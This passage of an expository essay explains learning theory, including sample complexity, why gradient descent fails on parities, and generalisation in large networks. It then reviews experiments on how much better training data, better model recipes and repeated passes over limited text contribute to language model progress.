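The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can improve on this rate for every function of that smoothness. With s = 1, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many examples when there is one input and 64 times as many when there are ten. With 784 inputs it takes 2^393 times as many, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen's network reads digits well after 50,000 images, so reading digits must be much easier to learn than the hardest smooth function of 784 inputs.

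One reason may be that real inputs fill only a small part of the space. Random pixels almost never look like a digit. If images of a digit vary mainly in ten or so ways, such as slant, thickness and the size of the loop, they lie near a ten-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) proves that for deep networks the smaller dimension replaces D in the rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the error would take about 64 times as many examples, which is difficult but possible.

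Functions can also be built from small parts. A total price that adds charges for distance, waiting time and luggage has three inputs, but each charge depends on only one. Stone showed in 1985 that such sums can be learned at the same rate as a function of one input, however many inputs they have. More generally, if a function is a chain of steps, *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the rate depends on the number of inputs to the step with the most, not on the total number of inputs. Older statistical methods could also exploit such structure, but the statistician had to specify it first. According to *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022), neural networks can adapt to it without this specification.

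Symmetry also reduces the number of examples needed, though by less. If the 20 switches sit in a ring and rotating the pattern of settings around it never changes the lamp, the 1,048,576 settings fall into 52,488 groups, each with a single answer. One example then gives the answer for about 20 settings. For the same reason, people add shifted copies of photographs to a training set or build the same assumption into the network through convolution.

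All these results are about what can be learned from the examples. The 2026 theorem applies to the network that fits the examples best among all networks of a certain kind, and does not establish whether training can find that network.

### When training misses a function that the data determine

If each connected switch counts as −1 when on and +1 when off, the parity is their product, which is −1 exactly when an odd number are on. Multiplying 20 such numbers takes 19 two-input steps, so parity is an easy function by the standard of the last few theorems. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) tried to teach parities to a network wide enough to represent any of them, connecting each input with probability one half. The network learned more slowly as the number of inputs grew, and at around 30 inputs it did no better than chance after any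 reasonable amount of training. Elimination needs about 32 random examples to learn a parity on 30 inputs.

Parities are hard to learn by gradient-based training because the gradient is practically the same whichever parity is the right one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compared the gradient for one parity with the average gradient over all parities on d inputs. They proved that the squared difference is, on average, at most G²/2^d, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For 30 inputs, 2^d is about a billion. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network does not help.

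Gradient descent has trouble learning parities because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all input settings, which makes them uncorrelated. A billion parities therefore behave like a billion perpendicular axes. The squares of the components of the network's current output along these axes add up to a fixed total, so the component along a typical axis is tiny. A gradient estimated from m random examples has noise of about 1/√m, so detecting a signal whose square is a billionth would take something like a billion examples. A better learner would need only 32.

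Barak and colleagues got networks to learn the version of the puzzle in which only a few switches matter, and the same theorem helps to explain why this worked. If exactly three of 30 switches matter, there are 4,060 candidates instead of a billion, so the bound allows the squared signal to be more than 250,000 times as large. Their analysis also rules out random search as the explanation, because a random search would succeed most often at the start, and they saw no early successes in a million runs. The weights on the relevant switches grew steadily during the long stretch in which the error barely moved. On larger puzzles, the number of training steps rose faster than the results on small puzzles had suggested.

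*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* proves its negative result for a learner that receives gradients with a small error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that this does not prove failure for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on a few random examples at a time. In principle, an algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual examples. An earlier version, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), conjectures that gradient descent could learn parities in reasonable time from carefully chosen starting weights. So the difficulty applies to ordinary training from ordinary starting weights, and researchers may find a way around it.

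More informative examples can also get around this limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained two networks to look at several small images, each showing a sloping line, and decide whether an odd or an even number of the lines sloped upwards. One network received only the final answer for each group of images, while the other also received the direction of each line. The second network learned much faster. As the groups grew, the first stopped making any progress, even though it trained for 20,000 steps and the second for only 2,500.

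The lamp is an extreme case. If an observer starts with all 20 switches off, turns them on one at a time and notes whether the lamp changes, a single recording determines the function, because the switches that change the lamp are the connected ones. Forethought counts experts' step-by-step solutions as higher-quality data for a similar reason. A final answer may determine the function but give gradient descent almost no signal, while the intermediate steps give it a target at every stage.

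### Why networks that can memorise also generalise

Nielsen's smaller network has 23,860 weights and biases. If each is stored in 32 bits, there are 2^763,520 possible networks, and the formula for a finite set of candidates requires about 10.6 million images to guarantee 95 per cent accuracy. The network reached that accuracy with 50,000. The gap is wider for larger networks, because the formula requires more examples as the network grows.

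In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a tighter count would not solve the problem. They gave the images in a standard dataset random labels, so there was no pattern to learn, and popular networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly. The same networks also fitted the true labels almost perfectly, and then did well on new images. Classical theory gives no useful guarantee for a set of candidates large enough to match any labels. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the attempts since then to explain how such networks can do well on new images.

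Most of the explanations are that training favors some perfect fits over others. This can happen without anyone designing it. Suppose a model predicts w₁ + w₂ for its only example, and the right answer is 2. The pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both weights at the same rate and stops at (1, 1), the fit with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient descent from zero also finds the fit with the smallest sum of squares in any linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Many researchers think that training deep networks similarly favors small weights, smooth curves or short descriptions.

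*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) connects this preference to the formula for finite sets. Many different weight settings make a network compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have far more settings than complicated ones. Suppose a learner drew weights at random until some setting matched all the examples. If a share p of all settings computes the true function, ln(1/p) replaces ln |H| in the formula. If one setting in a million computes it, the learner would need about 1,680 examples, however many parameters the network had. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that the share falls roughly exponentially as functions become more complex. They also found that networks changed to weaken this bias generalised worse, which is better evidence that the bias helps networks generalise than the pattern alone.

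*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. A complete table of lamp readings for a parity has 1,048,576 entries, but a few lines of code and a list of the connected switches can generate it. If the table were filled in by coin tosses, the chance of shortening it by even 100 bits would be below 1 in 10^29. Wolpert's theorem averages over tables of this random kind, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data look quite different. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tabular datasets on subjects such as airline delays, and the compressed labels took far less space than random ones would.

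Their bound states that, for a rule with a program of K bits and n examples, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If a rule can be described in 1,000 bits and is learned from 50,000 examples, its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error rate by at most about 8 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tabular data into grids of pixels and trained image networks on them. Bounds of this kind accounted for most of the networks' accuracy, even though the data were unrelated to photographs.

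Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn doubt that simplicity explains as much as this suggests. The classical theorems connect good generalisation to the size of the set of candidate functions, and they hold whatever the world is like. The newer accounts concern individual functions, and a function is simple only relative to a language for describing it. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation without an added assumption about the data. Bounds like that of Goldblum and colleagues always hold, but they are useful only if short rules fit the task.

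Parity supports their point about language. It has a very short program, but Barak and colleagues calculate that a network with random weights has an exponentially small chance of even resembling a parity of a few of its many inputs. A network's built-in preference also suits some tasks better than others. Damien Teney and colleagues (2025) report that networks with the common threshold neurons are close to the best possible design for classifying images, but not for learning from tables. This is compatible with the airline delay experiment, where image networks did much better than chance but were not necessarily the best learners for the task.

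### Rare cases and changed conditions

Applying the formula for finite sets to face recognition would require a set of candidate functions that is certain to contain the right one and small enough to give a useful answer. Nobody knows how to write down such a set, for much the same reason that nobody knows how to write the program. The theorems also set limits that hold for the worst function or the least helpful mix of examples, and a real task may need thousands of times fewer examples. People have to measure how fast a real model's error falls with more data, and the scaling laws that AI companies use are formulas fitted to such measurements.

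Even where a guarantee applies, it covers only new cases that come from the same source as the examples, in the same proportions. Suppose that fewer than 1 in 100 of the taxi firm's trips are longer than 8 km. A learner that has not learned the surcharge on those trips is wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of all trips, so it meets the target of ε = 0.01. If the firm then wins the contract for an airport 30 km out of town, the learner gets nearly every airport fare wrong.

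## Experiments that compare better data with better models

Researchers measure how much a language model gains from cleaner text or a better network design by training models with and without each change and comparing the results. To put both gains on one scale, they convert each into the compute it saves.

### Counting improvements in compute

Suppose a lab needs 8 × 10^18 FLOP to train a model that answers 60 per cent of an exam correctly, and a new method reduces this to 2 × 10^18. The new method has a compute-efficiency gain of 4, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. The method could be a new network design, optimiser or collection of text. If the lab still uses 8 × 10^18 FLOP, it gets a better model, roughly the one that the old method would have produced with 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

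The gain from a new method can depend on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with compute C. If f is 4 at one amount of compute and 40 at a million times that amount, a single figure for the gain means little unless the amount of compute is also given.

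The choice of performance measure also matters. The error in predicting the next token is useful for comparing network designs on the same text, but not for comparing collections of text, because a model can reach a low error on repetitive web pages without learning much. Researchers who compare collections usually score every model on the same exam questions or the same separate sample of text.

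### Millidge's bet

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which is any progress that growth in compute does not explain. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic advances have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

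The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that a large part of this second factor is better data. His main example is a pair of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have practically the same design and training set-up, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which was larger and much closer to the skills that people test. By his account, Llama 2 probably retains more information about things people don't test, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

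Training on a larger dataset also takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of data and compute, and Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence. To separate them, he proposed training an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, with the same compute. He strongly expects the data to matter more.

### Seven recipes and seven collections of text

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A recipe here means a network design with its optimiser, starting weights and training settings. They trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP each, and trained some at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they tried several network sizes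 and kept the best balance between size and amount of text. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and changing the model recipe improved it by a factor of 3.7. That is a factor of 1.51 a year for data and 1.24 a year for models. The runs were small. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so at a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a network of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, enough for such a run, so the experiment mainly compares the quality of the collections and gives little evidence about the effect of their size.

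The two kinds of improvement seemed hardly to interact. Patel and Han modeled each of the 49 scores as an average plus one amount for the recipe and another for the corpus, and this accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. But the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus improved on the 2019 pair by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. If the two kinds of improvement did not interact, one might expect their separate gains to multiply to about 44.

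Improvements in score can add up without the compute gains multiplying if scores rise more slowly at larger budgets. Suppose the old corpus and recipe score 40 with 10^17 FLOP, 48 with 10^18 and 52 with 10^19, and that a new corpus and a new recipe each add 4 points at any budget. Either one alone reaches 52 with 10^18 FLOP, a tenth of what the old pair needs, so each has a gain of 10. Together they add 8 points, so they reach 52 at the budget where the old pair scores 44, which is about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. The joint gain is then about 32, not 100. Noise in the scores could also lower the measured joint gain, as could a corpus and a recipe that correct the same weakness.

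The share of the gain credited to data then depends on which change comes first. If both single-change figures are measured from the 2019 corpus and recipe, changing the corpus first saves a factor of 12 and leaves only about 1.25 for the recipe. Changing the recipe first saves a factor of 3.7 and leaves about 4 for the corpus. On a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up, data accounts for 92 per cent of the joint gain in the first order and 52 per cent in the second. Data contributes more in both cases, but the experiment cannot determine how much more.

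Patel and Han add several cautions of their own:

- Each cell of the grid is a single training run, and the scores are noisy. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, for example, did better than GPT-2's at most budgets but worse at the largest.
- Ten easy benchmarks in ordinary English favour some collections. The Pile, a mixture that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because few of its texts help with such questions.
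- Much of the work on model design has gone into making very large training runs possible at all, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. That work saves almost nothing in a run of 10^19 FLOP, while the largest pretraining runs use around fifty million times as much.
- Most of the collections are selections from the same archive of the web, so the gains come from a finite stock. The experiment did not test text that experts write to order or synthetic data.

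### What curators do to web pages

OpenWebText consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, so those users did much of the selection. Most later collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A version that covers the archive up to 2023 contains 240 trillion tokens.

First, software extracts the readable text from a page's code and tries to leave out things like menus. Poor extraction produces broken documents even from good pages. Simple rules then remove obviously bad documents, and deduplication removes copies so that training does not waste compute on repeated pages. Next, a classifier, which is a small trained model, scores the remaining documents for quality. Finally, someone chooses the mixture, meaning how much of the training text comes from each source.

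*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much text remained.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a small classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Documents without many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
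| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The classifier depends on the examples of good text that its makers give it, and testing those examples by training a new model takes a lot of computing time. Training a model with about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes around 1,200 hours of processor time. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which produced the 2025 corpus in Patel and Han's grid, describes a check that takes about 110 hours. The researchers trained one such model almost to completion, then continued its training for 10 billion tokens with the candidate text making up 30 per cent of the mixture, and measured whether it improved. They used this check to pick positive examples, such as textbooks, answers that explain things simply, and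 pages that a language model had rated as educational. Random web pages served as negative examples. The finished classifier can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors, and filtering with it left about a trillion English tokens.

### Choosing text that resembles the exam

A classifier trained on textbooks and simple explanations will favour text that helps with exam questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, took this to its conclusion and selected text for its resemblance to benchmarks. The procedure has three steps:

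1. Convert about 14,000 practice questions from ten benchmarks, and 10 million web documents, into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are about similar things.
2. Let every question rank all the documents by closeness, and give each document the best rank it received from any question.
3. Train a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, run it over the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens.

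The researchers trained more than 500 models on text chosen in this and other ways, with budgets from about 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. The selected text had a compute-efficiency gain of 4.7 over the whole pool, which had already been filtered with rules like those in the table. The gain over DCLM-Baseline's classifier was 1.8 on this pool and 2.5 on a second pool.

The gains behind these averages varied widely between tests. On the second pool, the gain over the unselected text was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that scientific facts appear in particular documents, which a filter can find, whereas general language ability comes from text of every kind.

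Models trained on the selected text did worse on other tasks, scoring 44.2 on 39 benchmarks that were not used in the selection, against 46.3 for models trained on DCLM-Baseline. Part of Patel and Han's gain of 12.0 probably comes from text that suits exams, since OLMES consists of exam questions, and that part would shrink on other tasks.

### Why filtering may matter less for larger models

The Apple study also varied how much of the pool to keep. With 10^20 FLOP, models did best on the top 3 per cent, and with 10^23 on the top 30 per cent. A fitted formula for the best percentage,

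F = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25,

multiplies the share by ten for every 10,000-fold increase in compute. It would reach 100 per cent at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the largest pretraining runs use today, though the researchers warn that the formula may not hold that far out.

One reason is that the best data is scarce. The top 10 per cent of the second pool is about 630 billion tokens, and large models train on 15 trillion or more. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes how, for models that learn from images and captions, the best data also loses value each time a model sees it again, so the right filter depends on the compute budget. Researchers disagree about how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that ten passes over a strictly filtered collection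 could beat one pass over a collection ten times larger.

Shortage is not the whole explanation, because the best share rose in the Apple study even though no model saw a document twice. Larger networks also seem better at learning from poor text. Mohri and colleagues tested this by making five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl. They trained networks of different sizes on the original sample and on each filtered version until the results stopped improving. The smallest network, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the original, however long it trained. Networks with at least 330 million parameters did better on the original than on any filtered version after enough training.

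They then added bad data, including ordinary web pages with the words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the sample. Small networks got worse. With 330 million parameters, all but the largest of these additions improved the result, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". In a simplified mathematical model by Mohri and colleagues, a network with enough capacity handles each kind of text in a separate part of itself, while a network with too little has to compromise between them.

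The more text is available, the more compute it takes for training on unfiltered text to beat training on filtered text. A network with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the unfiltered text to beat RefinedWeb when the sample held 670 million tokens, but about ten passes when it held 10 billion. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the unfiltered web would beat training on filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs, so everyone still benefits from filtering. But the benefit is probably larger at 10^19 FLOP, where Patel and Han measured it, than at the scale of leading labs' training runs.

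### The Transformer's growing lead

Some improvements in model design instead save more compute as the budget grows. Forethought calls them scale-dependent in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). The main evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer with the LSTM, a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can look back at each earlier token directly.

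Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. No model can predict text perfectly, and they put the lowest possible error at 1.9. The error above that floor fell in a regular way with compute C:

error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

with α about 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To get within 3.4 of the floor, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and to get within 2.5 it needed 29 times less. Setting the two formulas equal shows how the lead grows. The Transformer's compute rises as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.067/0.093, or 0.72, so the gain rises as C^0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the budget.

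They extended the lines from these small runs, none of which used much more than 10^18 FLOP, to 1.3 × 10^22, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale they account for a total gain of about 3,360 since 2012, made up of three factors:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer
- 3.7 from a better balance between network size and amount of text, after DeepMind showed in 2022 that the two should grow equally and that labs following earlier advice had been making networks too large for their data
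- 2.6 from everything else they included, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order

The first two grow with compute and make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is fragile, because changing the gap between the two values of α by a quarter in either direction moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. An earlier version of the work extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and gave a total of more than 20,000.

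This result does not contradict Patel and Han, because the two experiments hardly overlap. Patel and Han's grid starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the biggest of the three factors. They also gave every recipe its best balance of network size and text, which removes the second. Only the third remains, and the studies agree that changes to the Transformer since 2017 save little at small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues also found the same shortfall when they combined improvements, with individual gains that should have multiplied to 21.7 giving only 7.9 together.

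Gundlach and colleagues' experiments did not test the effect of better data. They used a single collection of text because next-token error cannot be used to compare collections. From other people's work, they estimate that better data contributed a factor of 3 at most, but they consider this estimate too uncertain to include. They also mention that newer collections such as UltraFineWeb may have a larger effect. Gundlach's later *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyzes contests to train a small model as fast as possible. Architecture appears to account for most of the gains there, but the contestants all train on the same text, so this analysis does not test the effect of better data either.

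*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a rougher estimate that includes data. Karpathy's small open model nanochat matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better data. He chose the numbers so that they multiply to 600 and says that he has never trained a language model, so they show only that such a split is possible.

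### Why the totals do not add up

Anson Ho reviewed this evidence in February 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. His best guess is that better software, meaning algorithms and data together, cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring about a million-fold gain. Ho doubts that the differences between the two models' designs could explain a gain that large.

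Better data can explain part of the savings in compute. The largest savings come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from, using 3 per cent of the compute. Such figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so they overstate the saving. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very rapid gains, so Ho is not convinced that data can account for all of them.

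Scale-dependence can explain part of it too, because steady growth in budgets would keep increasing the gain from the Transformer without any new inventions. But the version of Gundlach and colleagues' work that Ho used implies 2.23 a year, well below his own guess, and it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Scale-dependence also cannot explain why models improved in the year before his review, when training compute barely grew. Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause of that improvement. He concludes that both explanations matter and that neither is clearly sufficient.

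Seven months later, Patel and Han reported an even lower joint figure of 1.57 a year. They expected this because their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale. Their experiment also left out distillation and everything after pretraining, where much of the recent progress has come from.

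## Experiments that add computing power to a fixed stock of data

Patel and Han gave every collection of text the same amount of compute. Other researchers keep the text fixed and raise the compute, which tests more directly how far compute can replace text. Labs may increasingly have to make this substitution. *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, a 2026 conference paper by Kim, Kotha and colleagues from Stanford University, cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

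### The Chinchilla formula

The usual starting point is a formula from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law to the errors:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error of a perfect predictor. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training. People call this the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team built to test it. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and clearly outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens with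 about the same compute.

The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. If a lab has one trillion tokens and trains on each of them once, the third term is 410.7/(10^12)^0.28, or 0.18, whatever the size of the network.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Extra error from network size | Extra error from limited data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 2.03 |
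| 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 1.94 |
| 1 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.90 |
| 10 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.88 |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.18 | 1.87 |

An excess of 0.18 means that the model typically gives the actual next token about 84 per cent of the probability that a perfect predictor would give it. With ten times the data, or ten trillion tokens, the excess falls to 0.094 and that share rises to 91 per cent. According to the formula, no amount of compute could produce this improvement without more data.

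The size of the excess is less certain than the published numbers suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from a chart and refitted the formula. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had distorted the predictions further. The new coefficients give an excess of 0.085 at one trillion tokens and 0.037 at ten trillion, so a tenfold increase in data reduces the excess by a similar proportion as before, but the excess itself is about half as large. The new formula fitted badly only for the five runs with the least data for their size, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

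The formula describes training that reads each token once, so D measures both the amount of distinct text and the length of training. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the third term partly to the limited number of training steps, and a lab that has run out of new text can still take more steps.

### Passing over the same text again

The taxi learner needed many steps on the same two receipts because one step used only part of the information in them. Developers have mostly trained language models on each text once because they had plenty of text, though Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

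Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what further passes are worth by training about 400 models. A network with 8.7 billion parameters that passed four times over 44 billion tokens ended with an error only 0.5 per cent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens. They summarise the value of repetition as an amount of effective data,

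D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimate at about 15. For one trillion different tokens, four passes count as 3.7 trillion fresh tokens and sixteen passes as 10.5 trillion. No number of passes counts as more than 16 trillion. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 16 trillion tokens would leave an excess of 0.083 instead of 0.18.

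This ceiling is too high for ordinary training. After enough passes, a network starts to memorise its text, and its error on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs, for example with 44 passes, but their formula leaves it out. They expected that better ways of discouraging memorisation could prevent this. Repetition also took much more compute when text was very scarce. With 100 million tokens, roughly what filtering leaves of the available Basque or Punjabi web text, the best results took about 7,000 times the compute of a single pass with a network of the recommended size.

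"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also tested computer code as a way to make up for a shortage of text. Replacing up to half of the English text with Python did not lower the average score on 19 language tasks. The paper therefore recommends doubling a text collection by adding code and training on the result four times, and predicts that this will work as well as having eight times as much text.

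### Weight decay, larger networks and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how low the error could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They began with the standard recipe, choosing the best number of passes through the data for each size of network. Eight passes were best for a network with 300 million parameters, and more passes increased its error. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest error with this recipe was 3.75, and three changes then reduced it.

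The first change was to increase the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidents in its examples. The usual setting is 0.1, and the best one for the largest networks was 3.2. At the peak learning rate used for the largest network, this setting shrinks the weights by 0.32 per cent per step, and one pass over the text takes about 760 steps. If a single document changes a weight, only about 9 per cent of that change is left when the document comes round again, compared with 93 per cent at the usual setting. A pattern that occurs in thousands of documents survives the shrinking because it keeps pushing the weight in the same direction.

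Once the weight decay held back memorisation, larger networks became useful again, because the extra parameters went into patterns that also helped on new text. The error followed the formula 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters, for networks up to 140 times larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This required retuning the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest network's weight decay for all sizes, larger networks no longer did steadily better.

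Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, which are groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. The networks in each ensemble learned from the same text, but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the formula predicts for a single network of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues explain this with a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. A reader can often recognise a 7 by either its horizontal bar or its slanted stem. A network that learns the bar first gets most sevens right, so little error remains to make it learn the stem. Another network may learn the stem first, and averaging the two uses both features. Ensembles worked best when their members were slightly overfitted, with about twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay that suited a single network.

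The results are easiest to compare by asking how much text the standard recipe would need to match them.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Result | Tokens the standard recipe would need | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | Measured | 418 million | 2.09 |
| One network of unlimited size, strong weight decay | Extrapolated | 458 million | 2.29 |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters | Measured | 750 million | 3.75 |
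| Unlimited number of networks of unlimited size | Extrapolated | 1,034 million | 5.17 |

The commonly quoted figure of 5.17 is a limit that nobody has reached, but most of the gain has been achieved. The gain also carried over to three sets of exam questions that Kim and colleagues had not used while developing the method, where the best ensemble did about 9 per cent better on average than the best model from the standard recipe.

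Their largest saving came from continuing to train the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on mathematics text. They used 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion and averaged the scores on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training on mathematics text | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3 |
| Published settings | 4 billion | 30.6 |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5 |
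| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 4 billion | 35.8 |
| The same, ensemble of four | 4 billion | 40.4 |
| The same, ensemble of eight | 4 billion | 40.6 |
| Published settings | 73 billion | 39.2 |

Kim and colleagues call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. The comparison favors the small collection, because the run on 73 billion tokens kept the published settings, and smaller batches alone added almost four points at 4 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay did not help here. The model had also been trained on trillions of tokens before the experiment, so the result shows how little additional text it needed to improve at mathematics, not how little text is enough to learn mathematics.

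### A contest and several conflicting results

The NanoGPT Slowrun turned this kind of training into a public contest. Every entry trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute, and the lowest error on separate text wins. The qlabs.sh post *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched the performance a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach. That is a tenfold saving in data within weeks of the contest's start. It is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because the baselines differ and a weaker baseline makes any saving look larger.

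The choice of baseline also explains much of a disagreement about diffusion language models. Instead of predicting the next token, a diffusion model learns to fill in tokens that have been hidden at random in a passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) claims that these models make better use of repeated text than ordinary, or "autoregressive", models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with networks of 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had an error of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the figures were 3.48 and 3.42. The figure for a diffusion model is an upper limit on its true error, so the two were about equally good. Most of the reported advantage came from comparing diffusion with an ordinary model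 whose weight decay was too weak to stop it memorising the training text.

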